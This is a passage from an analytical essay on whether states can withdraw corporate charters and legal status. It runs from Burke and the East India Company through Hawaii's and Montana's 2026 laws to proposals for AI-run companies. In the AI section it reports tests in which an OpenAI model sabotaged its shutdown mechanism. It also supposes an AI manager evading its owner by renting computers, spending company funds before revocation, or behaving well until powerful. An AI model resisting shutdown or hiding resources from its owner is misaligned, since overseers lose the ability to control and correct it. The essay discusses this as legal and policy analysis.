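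In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, Burke answered the objection by distinguishing the Company's charter from Magna Carta. Magna Carta protected rights that people already had by restraining power, whereas the Company's charter created power and a monopoly, which nobody has by nature. He then conceded almost everything the Company claimed, agreeing that it had bought its rights honestly, "over and over again", and that they included the command of sixty thousand soldiers and the government of thirty million people.

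His argument from there runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has a natural right to rule other people or to shut them out of a trade, so any such power must ultimately serve their benefit.
2. Power of this kind is a trust. Its holder must answer for it, and loses it by departing substantially from its purpose.
3. The Company's trust came from Parliament, so the Company had to answer to Parliament.
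4. If Parliament proved the abuse, the contract was broken and Parliament could take the power back.

Burke argued that the charter gave Parliament both a right and a duty to intervene, and so could not keep it out. The duty arose because Parliament would be an accomplice in any abuses it tolerated under its own authority. The Company's payments did not change this, he told the Commons, because Parliament had sold "our authority, not our controul", and had no right to sell its duties.

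Burke required proof that the matter was important and that the abuse was great, habitual and incurable in the Company as it stood. He would not destroy an established institution on the theory that merchants make bad rulers, since he had known merchants with the abilities of great statesmen and had also seen statesmen think like pedlars. Under his test, a government could not withdraw a charter merely because it had changed its mind. Inconvenience, the reason that the opponent of 1858 complained of hearing from ministers, would not have been enough either.

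Burke thought power over others was a trust with or without a charter, and he applied this even to rulers who seemed to hold their power from no human being. But his claim that the Company must answer to Parliament depended on where its power came from. He maintained that the Company held everything "by charter and by acts of parliament", which left out the *diwani*.

The Company's lawyers used this before the Lords on 15 December. According to the Lords' journal, they first presented William III's charter, then the Mughal orders of 1717 and the grant of the *diwani* in 1765. They also tried to show how much the territory had cost. An auditor testified that the embassy to the Mughal court had cost £78,234, a sum that stayed on the Company's Bengal books until 1774, when the directors had it written off to an account for territory. The Company's accountant put the net cost of its wars between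 1750 and 1765 at just over £5 million. On this view, the Company had paid for Bengal and Fox was proposing to take its property. A committee of shareholders later published the speeches by Rous, Dallas and the other lawyers in *The case of the East-India Company*.

The Lords voted against asking the judges for advice, so they never had a legal opinion on whether Burke's theory of forfeiture was sound. They then rejected the bill, though the charter was probably not the main reason. George III had let it be known that he would regard any peer who voted for the bill as his enemy. There was also a quarrel about who would gain from controlling India. Burke listed objections that the bill would give too much influence to the Crown, and too much to the ministers and their party. Still, the charter gave the Company a respectable argument and gave other corporations a reason to worry about what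 Parliament might do to them.

Pitt's government revived the bill the next year, and its changes show roughly how far the charter protected the Company. Fox would have replaced the directors, but Pitt left them in office under the Board of Control. They lost control of policy but kept a good deal of patronage. As late as 1858, they still appointed the governor-general, subject to the Crown's approval. Under the 1833 Act, the Board could write an order about war or peace and require a secret committee of the directors to send it on without disclosing it. Officers in India had to obey the order as if the directors as a whole had issued it.

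By 1858 the charter offered little protection. In July Lord Shaftesbury presented a last petition from the Company, which asked the Lords to hear its lawyers against the bill. According to Hansard, he told the Lords he disagreed with the request but thought so important a body should be able to put its final appeal on record. The directors had all sworn to govern India in trust for the Crown, so they could hardly claim it as a chartered right against the Crown.

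### If there had been no charter

Suppose the same merchants had conquered Bengal, and the emperor had given them the right to collect its taxes, without any document from the British Crown or Parliament, even though they might well have failed without one.

Without a charter, some of what Parliament did would have been impossible. It could not have let a term run out or given three years' notice, because there would have been no term. In 1833 it could not have offered a renewal in return for the Company's property. Burke could still have argued that power over others is a trust, but not that this trust came from Parliament. He admitted that if Parliament had nothing to do with the charter, its members might have had "some sort of Epicurean excuse to stand aloof". In 1858 the drafters would have had no existing charter law in which to replace the Company with a minister.

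Without a charter, most of the other steps would have been harder but still possible. Parliament could still have set up a board to supervise British merchants in India. It could have declared the Crown sovereign over whatever they conquered and ordered them to hand it over. The merchants would have had a better claim to compensation, particularly for land and revenues that Indian rulers had given them. Parliament could also have used money, force and public anger against them.

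Without a corporation, the practical transfer would probably have caused the most trouble. The merchants would have traded as partners, perhaps in several groups. One group might have employed the soldiers while another held the treaties and a third owed the debts. The government would have had to trace these arrangements, and a partner who moved his money to France could have put it out of reach. With the Company, Parliament could deal with one body whose name was already on the contracts. A modern state can often do the same with a business that has no charter, because most large businesses register as companies.

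## Is ordinary company law a grant that a state can withdraw?

The best reply to the argument from the missing charter is that every registered company, including an AI-run one, has a general charter. It gets its legal personhood, and usually its limited liability, from a law the state wrote for everybody, and the legislature can generally withdraw these benefits.

The reply is mostly right in law but weaker in practice. American states have been withdrawing company powers since the nineteenth century, but the biggest businesses affected carried on under another state's law. In 2026 Hawaii and Montana tried again, by removing political spending from the powers that their company law confers.

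### From special charters to registration

Until the early nineteenth century, people who wanted to form a corporation in Britain or the United States normally needed a charter or an Act of their own. American legislatures passed thousands of these, many for banks, bridges, canals and toll roads. Each one was a separate political decision, so legislators could fix the company's purpose, cap its capital and limit how long it could exist. They could also favour their friends, and some took bribes.

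The remedy was general incorporation, which lets anyone form a company by filing the required papers, without a special act of the state. New York opened it to certain manufacturers in 1811, but limited their companies to $100,000 of capital and a life of twenty years. Connecticut extended it to any lawful business in 1837. Britain allowed companies to form by registration in 1844 and added limited liability in 1855. The early laws kept many of the old limits on size, purpose and duration, but most of those limits disappeared over the following decades.

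Registration is still a grant, but unlike the East India Company, a registered company never has to ask the state for more time. The state registers a company without judging whether that particular company deserves to exist, so no later review is due.

A general grant is also awkward to withdraw because so many companies hold it. A state usually has to prove misconduct in court to take it from one company. A legislature can change it for all companies by passing a law, but that law would also apply to bakeries and hospitals.

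### Concession, contract or real body?

How much the state can take back depends partly on what a company is, which lawyers have long disputed. Concession theory holds that a corporation exists and has powers only because the state concedes them. Montana's voters have just put this view into law. The findings in the Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* describe corporations as "creations of statute" and their legal status as a conditional grant.

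A rival view holds that a company is a set of contracts among investors, managers, lenders and workers, and that the state only supplies a convenient standard form. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out a well-known version in 1976. Some history supports this view, since many businesses in eighteenth-century England operated as companies without a charter. Their members signed a deed, had trustees hold the property, and sometimes included contract clauses that let creditors collect only from the company's funds.

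The German legal historian Otto von Gierke thought that guilds, towns and churches were real bodies with wills of their own, which the law recognised rather than created. An AI-run company might seem to fit this description better than most, because a single system could make its decisions, though Gierke was writing about groups of people. Even if an organisation has a will, it doesn't follow that the law must let it own land.

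Contracts can reproduce a good deal of company law, but they bind only the people who agree to them. If a company's van hits a pedestrian, the shareholders can't rely on a contract to block her claim against them, because she never agreed to one. In 2000, the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman pointed out that it would be even harder to use contracts to protect a company's property from its shareholders' personal creditors, since every shareholder would need the consent of everyone he owed money to. The concession theorists are right about protections like these, but their case is much weaker for a company's factories, staff or reputation, which the state did not supply.

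### How states kept the right to change their minds

In 1769 the royal governor of New Hampshire granted a charter to Dartmouth College in the name of George III. The charter set up a board of twelve trustees who chose their own successors. In 1816 the state legislature turned the college into a university, raised the number of trustees to twenty-one and let the governor appoint the new ones. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's treasurer, who had sided with the state and kept the seal and account books.

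In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court found for the old trustees. The Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair the obligation of contracts, and Chief Justice John Marshall held that the charter was a contract. His opinion also gives the most famous American statement of concession theory, that a corporation is "an artificial being" that exists "only in contemplation of law".

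Tom Moore, a senior fellow at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, cites the case as authority that a corporation exists only because a state says so. That is a fair reading of Marshall's opinion, but New Hampshire lost, and under the decision a state could create a corporation and then be unable to alter it.

Another of the judges, Joseph Story, explained that a state could avoid this by reserving the power to amend a charter in the grant itself. States followed this suggestion. Massachusetts declared in 1831 that its legislature could amend or repeal any charter it issued from then on, and other states put similar clauses into their constitutions and general company laws. Anyone who forms a company under such a law accepts the clause.

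The Supreme Court enforced these clauses. Massachusetts repealed the charter of a Boston freight railway and allowed a new company to take over its tracks. In *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1882), the Court upheld the repeal and held, in a passage Moore quotes, that the legislature "need give no reason for its action". Ten years later, in *Hamilton Gaslight Co. v. Hamilton*, it held that the legislature's motive did not matter either, however harsh the result for the company.

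In *Greenwood*, though, the Court also held that repeal did not destroy the property and contracts that the railway had acquired while it lawfully existed. The new company had to pay for the tracks. By contrast, under the old English rule that William Blackstone described in the 1760s, a dissolved corporation's land went back to whoever had given it, and all debts owed by or to the corporation were cancelled. American courts and legislatures abandoned this rule during the nineteenth century because it ruined creditors and shareholders who had done nothing wrong. When a state revokes a company's existence today, the company's wealth goes to its creditors and shareholders because legislators chose that policy.

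A state could also go to court. In a suit called *quo warranto*, Latin for "by what authority", the attorney general required a company to show its right to do what it was doing. If the company had abused its charter, the judges could revoke it or forbid the company to use a particular power.

### Standard Oil in Ohio

John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated the Standard Oil Company in Ohio in 1870, and within about ten years they and their allies were refining most of America's oil. Ohio law made it hard for one company to own others, so their lawyer, Samuel Dodd, devised a trust instead. In January 1882 the shareholders of some forty companies handed their shares to nine trustees and received certificates in return. The trustees then ran the companies as one business from New York. The trust needed no state charter, so there was none for a state to revoke.

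Ohio could act only against the trust member it had incorporated. Its attorney general, David Watson, came across the trust agreement in a book, and in 1890 he brought a *quo warranto* suit asking the Ohio Supreme Court to forfeit the company's charter. The company answered that the agreement was among its shareholders and that it had signed nothing itself.

The court ruled against the company on 2 March 1892. The judges held that the company could not rely on its separate legal personality when nearly all its shareholders had acted together, and that it had given control of its affairs to outside trustees in order to create a monopoly. But Ohio law allowed only five years to seek the heaviest penalty, forfeiture of the charter, and the agreement was eight years old when Watson sued. The court therefore let the company keep its charter and took away only its power to take part in the trust.

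The trustees announced that they would dissolve the trust. They took years to give certificate holders shares in twenty separate companies, and the same small group of men kept control of each one. In 1897 another attorney general, Frank Monnett, went back to court and accused the company of ignoring the judgment.

New Jersey had meanwhile changed its law to let one company own shares in others, so a company there could do openly what the trustees had done by private agreement. In 1899 Rockefeller's group made Standard Oil of New Jersey the parent of the whole business, and the Ohio company became one of its subsidiaries.

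Ohio's judgment had not affected the refineries, the pipelines, the customers or the men who ran the business. Those men owned their shares as individuals, so they needed a legal form for the business but did not much care which state supplied it. New Jersey welcomed them because it earned fees from every company that registered there. A state could make money by offering easier terms whenever another state tightened its own.

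It is tempting to think that Ohio failed because its judges were too lenient, but New York had already tried the harsher penalty. In 1890 its highest court upheld the forfeiture of the North River Sugar Refining Company's charter because the company had joined a similar trust in sugar. The sugar trust reorganised the next January as a New Jersey company. New Jersey itself tightened its law in 1913, and Delaware gradually took its place as the state where large companies registered. (The federal break-up of Standard Oil in 1911 did not depend on who had issued its charters.)

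### Hawaii and Montana try again

Hawaii's Act 11 and Montana's Initiative 194 use the same power that Ohio used, but apply it to every company at once. Montana's version comes from the Transparent Election Initiative, led by Jeff Mangan, a former head of the state's campaign-finance watchdog. Moore's work for the Center for American Progress helped inspire it.

| | Hawaii: Act 11 | Montana: Initiative 194 |
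|---|---|---|
| How it became law | The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 | Voters approved it on 3 November 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Power removed | Spending for or against candidates, parties or ballot questions | The same |
| Consequence of breach | The spending is void, and penalties may follow | The spending is void, and the company forfeits its charter privileges |
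| Companies from elsewhere | Covered, and the whole Act falls if a court finally limits this rule | Covered, but they keep privileges that other states gave them |

Hawaii's company law used to give a corporation "the same powers as an individual" to do whatever was necessary or convenient for its business. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) replaces these with "artificial-person powers", which are the same except that they exclude election spending. A corporation can still sue, borrow, own land and buy shares in other companies. The Act also describes a corporation's existence as "a conditional grant of legal status", which the state may withdraw completely at any time. The bill was popular with both parties, and the state House passed it by 50 votes to one, according to Ballotpedia.

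Lawyers call an act beyond a company's powers *ultra vires*. Under modern company law, this limit on powers has little effect, since a company usually cannot escape a contract by arguing that it had no power to sign it. Hawaii and Montana have brought the limit back, but only for political spending.

Montana's initiative applies to any "artificial person", meaning an entity whose existence, legal status or limited liability comes from Montana law. It also covers entities from elsewhere that do business or hold property in the state, and paying for political spending there counts as doing business. The summary printed for voters mentioned non-profits, trusts, partnerships, trade associations and unincorporated associations as well as corporations. News organisations may still publish commentary, and individuals, public bodies and political committees are exempt.

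An AI-run company registered in Montana would be an artificial person like any other, because the definition doesn't depend on who makes the decisions. An AI organisation with no legal form anywhere would be harder to fit into that definition. If it has no legal status, the state can't limit it by putting conditions on that status.

In Montana, a company that breaks the rule forfeits its charter privileges "as a matter of law", including limited liability, perpetual duration and the right to continue under its own name when its members change. To get them back, it must give up the full amount it spent, promise to comply in future and meet any other conditions the state sets. There is no exception for small sums, so shareholders could lose their protection from the company's debts over a modest donation. The secretary of state must, however, write rules for notice and a hearing.

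Both states seem to have foreseen the New Jersey problem. If the rule bound only local companies, a business could register in Delaware and go on spending. In Hawaii, a final judgment that limits the clause on out-of-state companies in any respect would invalidate the whole Act, presumably because legislators did not want to restrict local companies while leaving outsiders free to spend. Montana's answer is weaker, because a Delaware company that breaks the rule keeps the limited liability Delaware gave it and forfeits only what Montana conferred. The voters' summary describes this as "all privileges to do business in Montana", and the loss of these might or might not deter a national company.

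### The lawsuits

Montana's voters approved the initiative by 65 per cent to 34, with 97 per cent of votes counted. Opponents filed suit at 11:15 on election night, eighteen minutes before the Associated Press called the race, according to the Montana Free Press report *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The plaintiffs include the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, and the state Republican Party. Winger (2026) notes in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending* that the party is not a corporation, but it argues that it would lose the benefit of corporate spending on its candidates.

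On 16 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, whose job is to defend and enforce the initiative, announced that his office would not defend it in federal court. He said it infringes free speech, according to O'Neil (2026) in *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*. Within days, the group behind the initiative asked to defend it instead, according to O’Brien (2026) in *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban on corporate*.

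The case first went to Judge William Mercer and is now before Judge Brian Morris. *Citizens United and the judge hearing Mont. ban on corporate political money* (O'Brien 2026) notes that Morris has ruled on such a ban before. He sat on the Montana Supreme Court in 2011 when it upheld the state's 1912 ban on corporate political spending. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision the following year.

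Hawaii faces two suits, both before the federal judge Leslie Kobayashi. The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, another think tank, sued on 5 June, and the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, followed in September. Both asked her to suspend the Act while she considers their cases. She heard arguments in the first case on 13 October. She cancelled a hearing in the second and will decide it on the written briefs. She had not ruled in either case by 13 November, according to the *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), which is on the website of a group that supports the Act.

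Hawaii has defended its law, although, according to a plaintiff's press release in the Hawaii Free Press (2026), its attorney general, Anne Lopez, had warned legislators that it was "likely impossible to defend". The governor has since decided not to reappoint her. In *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?* (Fukumoto 2026), a columnist urged state senators to ask her proposed successor for his position on the law.

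Few other states have followed. Skinner (2026), in *States Chart Path to Make Supreme Court’s Citizens United Ruling Obsolete*, found that similar proposals in Arizona, California, Georgia, Kansas and Maryland all failed to get out of committee.

### Can a state withdraw the power to speak?

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment protects corporations' independent political spending. Moore argues that this doesn't settle the matter against Hawaii and Montana, because the case concerned companies to which states had already given the power to spend. The Court held that government may not stop those companies from using that power, but it did not hold that a state has to grant it.

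Montana's Supreme Court used a similar distinction in a spring 2026 case about a related initiative, finding that the text "speaks only to powers, not rights", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *Addressing Questions Surrounding Hawaii’s Bold Move To Undo Citizens United*. That finding helps the supporters somewhat, but it describes the initiative's wording, and a federal court may care more about its effect.

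The main objection relies on the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which holds that a government can be free to refuse someone a benefit but not free to offer it on condition that he gives up a constitutional right. For example, a city doesn't have to rent out market stalls, but it can't reserve them for traders who promise never to criticise the mayor. Challengers think Hawaii and Montana are attaching this kind of condition to limited liability. Owen Yeates, the lead lawyer for the Montana plaintiffs, said in a press release quoted by Skinner, "Calling censorship a restriction on corporate privileges doesn’t make it constitutional."

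Part of this doctrine grew out of cases about state licences for companies. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), which Moore relies on, the Supreme Court allowed states to admit out-of-state companies on almost any terms. Arkansas used that freedom to cancel the licence of any such company that took a dispute to federal court. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 1922 because a company has a constitutional right to use the federal courts, and a state may not make it give up that right in return for a licence.

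Moore replies that nobody surrenders anything, because a company that never had the power to spend has no right to give up. He adds that the people who form a company keep all their own rights. He cites *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Court let the federal government bar clinics from giving abortion counselling in a programme it funded, because they could still give it outside the programme. He argues that a company's owners can likewise still spend their own money on politics.

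The comparison with *Rust* works only if the owners are the ones speaking, because they have another outlet and the company does not. The company may not even give money to a political committee. Unlike Moore, the law firm Holtzman Vogel argues in *Hawaii Governor Signs First-of-Its-Kind Legislation to Circumvent Citizens United; Legal Challenges Expected* that a corporation's statutory powers cannot be separated from the free-speech rights of the individuals who make it up. This is close to the contract view of the company, in which people who speak through a company are exercising their own rights together, whereas Moore's case depends on the concession view.

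The challengers seem more likely to win. The majority in *Citizens United* rejected the argument that companies owe something in return for limited liability and perpetual life, and held that a state cannot demand that they give up First Amendment rights as "the price of those special advantages". Moore can answer that the case concerned taking rights away, not declining to grant powers, but a judge may well think the two differ only in how the law is drafted. His nineteenth-century cases concerned railways, gas and insurance, and they all came before the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to the states. Even so, he is right that no court has decided this exact question, and the present Supreme Court could rule unexpectedly.

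If the two laws fall, states will still be able to withdraw other powers. In 1932 North Dakota's voters banned most corporations from farming and made them sell the farmland they already owned within ten years. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1945 after a Minnesota hospital company challenged it. Owning farmland isn't a constitutional right in the way that speech is, so a state worried about AI-run companies could probably defend a ban on their owning certain kinds of property more easily than a ban on their paying for advertisements.

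It is also unclear whether an AI-run company could use the free-speech argument. If the right belongs to the people who make up the company, an AI-run company would have it if it had human shareholders, but might not otherwise. But the Supreme Court has also reasoned that the public has an interest in hearing political speech whoever the speaker is, which would support an AI-run company's claim as much as any other company's.

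### What withdrawal takes away, and what it leaves

Withdrawal does the most damage when a state takes away a company's legal form, and its legal personhood with it. For Standard Oil that would have been a nuisance, because Rockefeller and his partners could have owned the refineries themselves. AI systems cannot own anything under present law. If an AI-run company lost its legal form, its property would have to go to someone who could hold it, and a human owner or a liquidator would then have a say over it. In this respect, an AI-run company could depend on company law more than Standard Oil did.

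Limited liability works differently because it protects the shareholders. A company's own assets are always available to its creditors. Montana's penalty should deter a business with wealthy owners, who might have to pay its debts. It would be a much weaker deterrent for an AI-run company whose only shareholder was another company with no assets.

If a state removes a single power from a company, such as political spending, the company keeps its money. It can still pay dividends, and its owners can spend them on politics under their own names. The Center for American Progress presents this as an advantage, because all the money in Hawaii's elections would then come from identifiable people. That would make election spending more open, but a rich company's owners would still have a lot of money to spend on politics.

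Withdrawing the grant also leaves in place whatever made the business valuable. After the *Greenwood* case, the railway's shareholders kept their claim to its property. Standard Oil's managers still knew how to refine oil cheaply, and shopkeepers still wanted to buy it. A company that ran on AI would still have its models, data and customers the day after it lost its registration. Some of those customers might be hospitals or government offices, which would have their own reasons to ask the state to reconsider.

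If a state withdraws a company's registration, the owners can register somewhere else, and the first state may have to accept the result. In 1974 the US Supreme Court ruled that Mississippi could not bar a Tennessee cotton merchant from its courts for failing to register there, because the company was engaged in trade between states. In the European Union, a Danish couple registered a company in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum-capital rule, although they planned to do business only in Denmark. Denmark refused to register a branch of the company, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that it had to.

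Moving is harder for an organisation that is already in court. In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group that New York had incorporated in 1871. The association filed for bankruptcy in Texas and said it would reincorporate there. A federal judge threw out the filing in 2021 because its purpose was to gain an unfair advantage over the New York regulators. The next year a New York judge refused to allow dissolution. He found that the alleged misconduct had mainly harmed the association's own members and donors, and that the state had less drastic remedies.

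## What permissions would an AI-run business need, and who could withdraw them?

An AI-run business needs a place on the company register, a bank account, computers to run on, and a person to sign the documents that officials will not accept from a machine. The state controls some of these directly, and banks and cloud-computing firms control others. In the simplest arrangement, the owner of an ordinary company gives the AI its authority and can take it back.

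Lawyers have proposed several ways to reduce the human role in a business, and in 2026 Argentina's government tried to make one of them law. It may already be possible to leave software in charge of an American company that has no owners. But the best-known AI-run shops have all acted for companies that people own and manage, and those people could have closed the shops at any time.

### A human owner and an AI manager

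The simplest way to set up an AI-run business requires no new law. Someone registers a company, keeps the shares, and lets an AI system order the stock, set the prices and deal with customers. The law treats the AI system as the company's tool, so the contracts it makes bind the company. Nearly every American state has adopted a 1999 model statute under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it at the time.

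How much control the owner can hand to an AI depends on the type of company. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible because its owners can settle most questions of management in a private operating agreement. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and its registry began compulsory identity checks on directors in November 2025. A director who approved whatever the AI suggested would satisfy these rules, but the authorities could still summon that director.

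The owner can end the AI's authority without going to court. She would also have to change the passwords, and the bank would help her because the account belongs to the company. The AI might interfere. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. That model was in a test environment and had no money. An AI manager with a company's funds might be able to rent a second computer before the owner noticed a problem.

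If the state struck the company off the register, this would affect the owner much more than the AI system. She could carry on the business in her own name with the same system, but she would be personally liable for the business's debts.

### A company with no members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to take the owner out. It uses an ordinary LLC and has four steps:

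1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers to the LLC whatever the software needs, such as money and computers.
4. She resigns, and nobody replaces her.

The software is not a legal person, but it controls the LLC, which still is one, and no human has the right to overrule the software. Bayern thought this arrangement came close enough to legal personhood for most business purposes and needed no new legislation.

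Lawyers have mostly doubted the last step. Many states base their LLC laws on a uniform act that dissolves a company after ninety consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace. He also suggested having two LLCs own each other, so that neither would ever lack a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in 2018 that the people who wrote these statutes never meant to let software run a company by itself, and that courts would not read the statutes that way. Bayern defended his reading the following year, but no court seems to have decided who is right. A judge faced with two shell companies that own each other and are both run by a computer program would probably look hard for a reason to side with Scherer.

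Even if Bayern is right about company law, his LLC would have trouble with other authorities. An American company needs a tax number to employ people or, usually, to open a bank account, and the tax service asks for the name of an individual who is responsible for the company. Banks have to identify a human being with significant control over a new business customer. The founder could meet these requirements before she resigned, but afterwards the records would be wrong, and a bank that found out might close the account.

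Nobody inside a memberless company can withdraw the AI's authority, because the only person who could have amended the operating agreement has left. The state can still dissolve the company. This would be more final than dissolving a company with an owner, who could take the remaining property and start again. A memberless company's remaining property might go to the state as ownerless after creditors had taken their share.

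### Choosing where to register

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, thought Bayern's discovery was dangerous. In a 2018 article he used the term "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity with no human controller. He expected such entities to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over organisations run by people who can go to prison. Registration would help them by giving each one a legal identity, and anyone who dealt with it would see an ordinary company name.

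LoPucki thought little depended on Bayern's four steps. He argued that an algorithm could lawfully control most types of company in most countries. A government that wanted to ban this would have to find the offenders, and American states generally do not know who controls the companies they register. A company that was caught could move its registration quickly and cheaply, and some other jurisdiction would probably take it, as New Jersey took Standard Oil. Delaware now gets more than a fifth of its state revenue from companies.

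American law has become somewhat more favourable to secrecy since he wrote. To form an LLC in Delaware, a founder has to supply little more than a registered office address and the name of an agent there. Congress passed a law in 2021 that would have made most small companies report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Wyoming and Tennessee have also competed to attract decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) by letting them register as companies. A DAO's rules run as software on a blockchain, a shared digital record that no single party controls, and holders of its digital tokens usually vote on what it does.

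LoPucki's argument is much stronger for registration than for the other things a business needs. A company that leaves Delaware for a more permissive registry still has to satisfy a bank, and small foreign banks depend on large American and European ones to send dollars and euros abroad. If the company owns a warehouse in Ohio, a court there can order the warehouse seized wherever the company is registered. A ban on algorithmic control could therefore keep such companies out of most legitimate business even if it failed to stop them from registering anywhere in the world. It would work less well against criminals, LoPucki's main worry, because they have their own ways of moving money.

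### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want the state to openly register "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which are companies that humans own and AI systems run. Their reason is that if seventeen copies of an AI system work on a task alongside models from three other firms, and one of these AIs breaks into a neighbour's network, nobody may be able to tell which AI did it or whose it was.

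Every A-corp would need an identifiable human owner listed on a public register, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was recorded there. The owner would give the AI manager a private digital key, which works like an unforgeable signature. The manager could then issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. In the paper's example, one copy of an AI assistant may view but not change a household's network settings, while another may spend up to $100. A shop or bank dealing with either copy would check its token against the register in a fraction of a second and refuse any transaction the token didn't allow.

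The A-corp would be responsible for anything an AI did with its credentials. It could not excuse itself by saying a junior AI had exceeded its instructions, because the law would not recognise junior AIs. Human owners would have limited liability by default, but courts could reach their personal assets if they had committed fraud or left the A-corp with too little capital. An owner who had told the AI to break the law would get no protection from the company.

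Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make AI systems easier to deter. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI system needs money, energy and computing power for almost any goal.
2. If A-corps hold these resources, an AI manager will be careful to share control only with AI systems that have the same goals.
3. A-corps whose managers are careless about this will lose their money and fail.
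4. The A-corps that survive will act like single agents with consistent goals, so a fine that costs them resources will change their behaviour.

The argument depends heavily on AI systems having no better source of resources. According to the paper, voluntary registration would not be enough, because a pedestrian does not choose which delivery robot hits her, and a money launderer would rather deal with an AI that has no credentials. The law would therefore eventually have to require AI agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and require businesses to check that they had. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the AI caused, and an unregistered AI would lose access to the legitimate financial system.

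A fine is also a weak deterrent for an A-corp with almost nothing in its account. The paper suggests that businesses might refuse to deal with an A-corp that could not pay for its mistakes, but the pedestrian has no such choice. Compulsory insurance or minimum capital seems the obvious remedy, and either would be another permission that somebody could withdraw.

Revocation would be unusually effective against an A-corp. The owner or the register could cancel a key, and the next bank or supplier to check it would refuse the transaction. The A-corp would then lose much of its practical power along with its legal power, unlike the trading companies whose charters governments revoked. But an AI that saw the cancellation coming could spend the A-corp's money first, because the master key would let it dispose of everything the A-corp owned. The courts could try to recover the money, which would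 be easier if it had gone to another registered A-corp than if it had gone abroad.

Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI system could behave well until it had enough power to stop doing so. An A-corp might help such a system by giving it a lawful way to get rich. Arbel and colleagues reply that the AI would look for resources anyway, and that the state can legally confiscate wealth it can see. That is a good reason to prefer a rich A-corp to an AI with hidden wealth, though it assumes that the state will still be strong enough to confiscate the A-corp's wealth. A separate worry is that A-corps might gradually push people out of the economy.

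### Argentina's non-human corporation

Stanciuc (2026) found in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that Milei's "non-human corporation" would still need humans under the bill he sent to Congress. AI agents could run a company that signed contracts and held assets, and human shareholders would be optional. But even the most autonomous version, which the drafters modelled on the DAO, would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter, who would set the company up and have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

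The promoter's liability to outsiders for those obligations ends once the company is properly registered and takes them over. Creditors then have a claim on the company's assets and can also pursue its administrators for deliberate wrongdoing or breaches of the law. Under the bill, a DAO's administrators must be human.

The bill, numbered PE-193/26 in the Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14*, reached Congress on 29 May 2026 as part of a complete replacement for the 1972 companies law. In that resolution, the provincial senate asked the province's national senators to defend provincial autonomy against parts of the text. Under articles 258 to 265, which cover DAOs, only members whose identity the company has checked may buy or transfer a stake. A DAO dissolves if its main software can never run again, or if someone changes the software so that it no longer identifies the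 members. The bill does not make an AI system itself a legal person.

The government's case is partly about safety and partly about competition. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, told senators in June that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). At a hearing on 11 August, the lawyer and technology entrepreneur Sebastián Heredia Querro complained that Argentine founders had to leave the country because Delaware's laws suited them better (Senado de la Nación, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*). This is the competition that LoPucki warned about, and Heredia Querro would like Argentina to win it.

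Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, told the same hearing that the old law needed changing, but that this bill would make companies a trap, useful only for letting businessmen avoid all responsibility. Matías Álvarez, the head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit, disagreed and thought the bill kept and strengthened the controls on money laundering. El Cronista, a business newspaper, had already pointed out that founders have to pay in a quarter of a company's capital at the start, and that it is hard to see how an AI could have its own money for this unless a human gave it some. The newspaper also asked who would go to prison if an AI committed fraud.

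By 19 August the government was backing down. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, promised to make responsibility for automated companies much firmer, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). The newspaper concluded that a company with no human participation was now ruled out. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) also reported that companies using AI would have to add a responsible person.

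The concession may be smaller than it looked. Bullrich spoke of having human beings responsible, but she also said the board would need at least one *legal* person competent to control the automated systems, and a legal person can be another company. If the final text allows this, an AI-run company could satisfy the rule by appointing a second company, and senators would need a further rule to ensure that a human was responsible for the second one. A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, also covers automated companies and includes human responsibility in its title, *Régimen de modernización societaria, jurisdicción ágil y responsabilidad humana (SIMOSO)*.

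At the end of August, the government was still negotiating changes to win votes in the Senate (Beraza, 2026, *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*). It later called Congress into extraordinary session for all of December, with the 2027 budget and electoral reform at the top of the agenda (La Arena, 2026, *El Gobierno oficializó el llamado a Sesiones Extraordinarias*).

### Doing without a legal form

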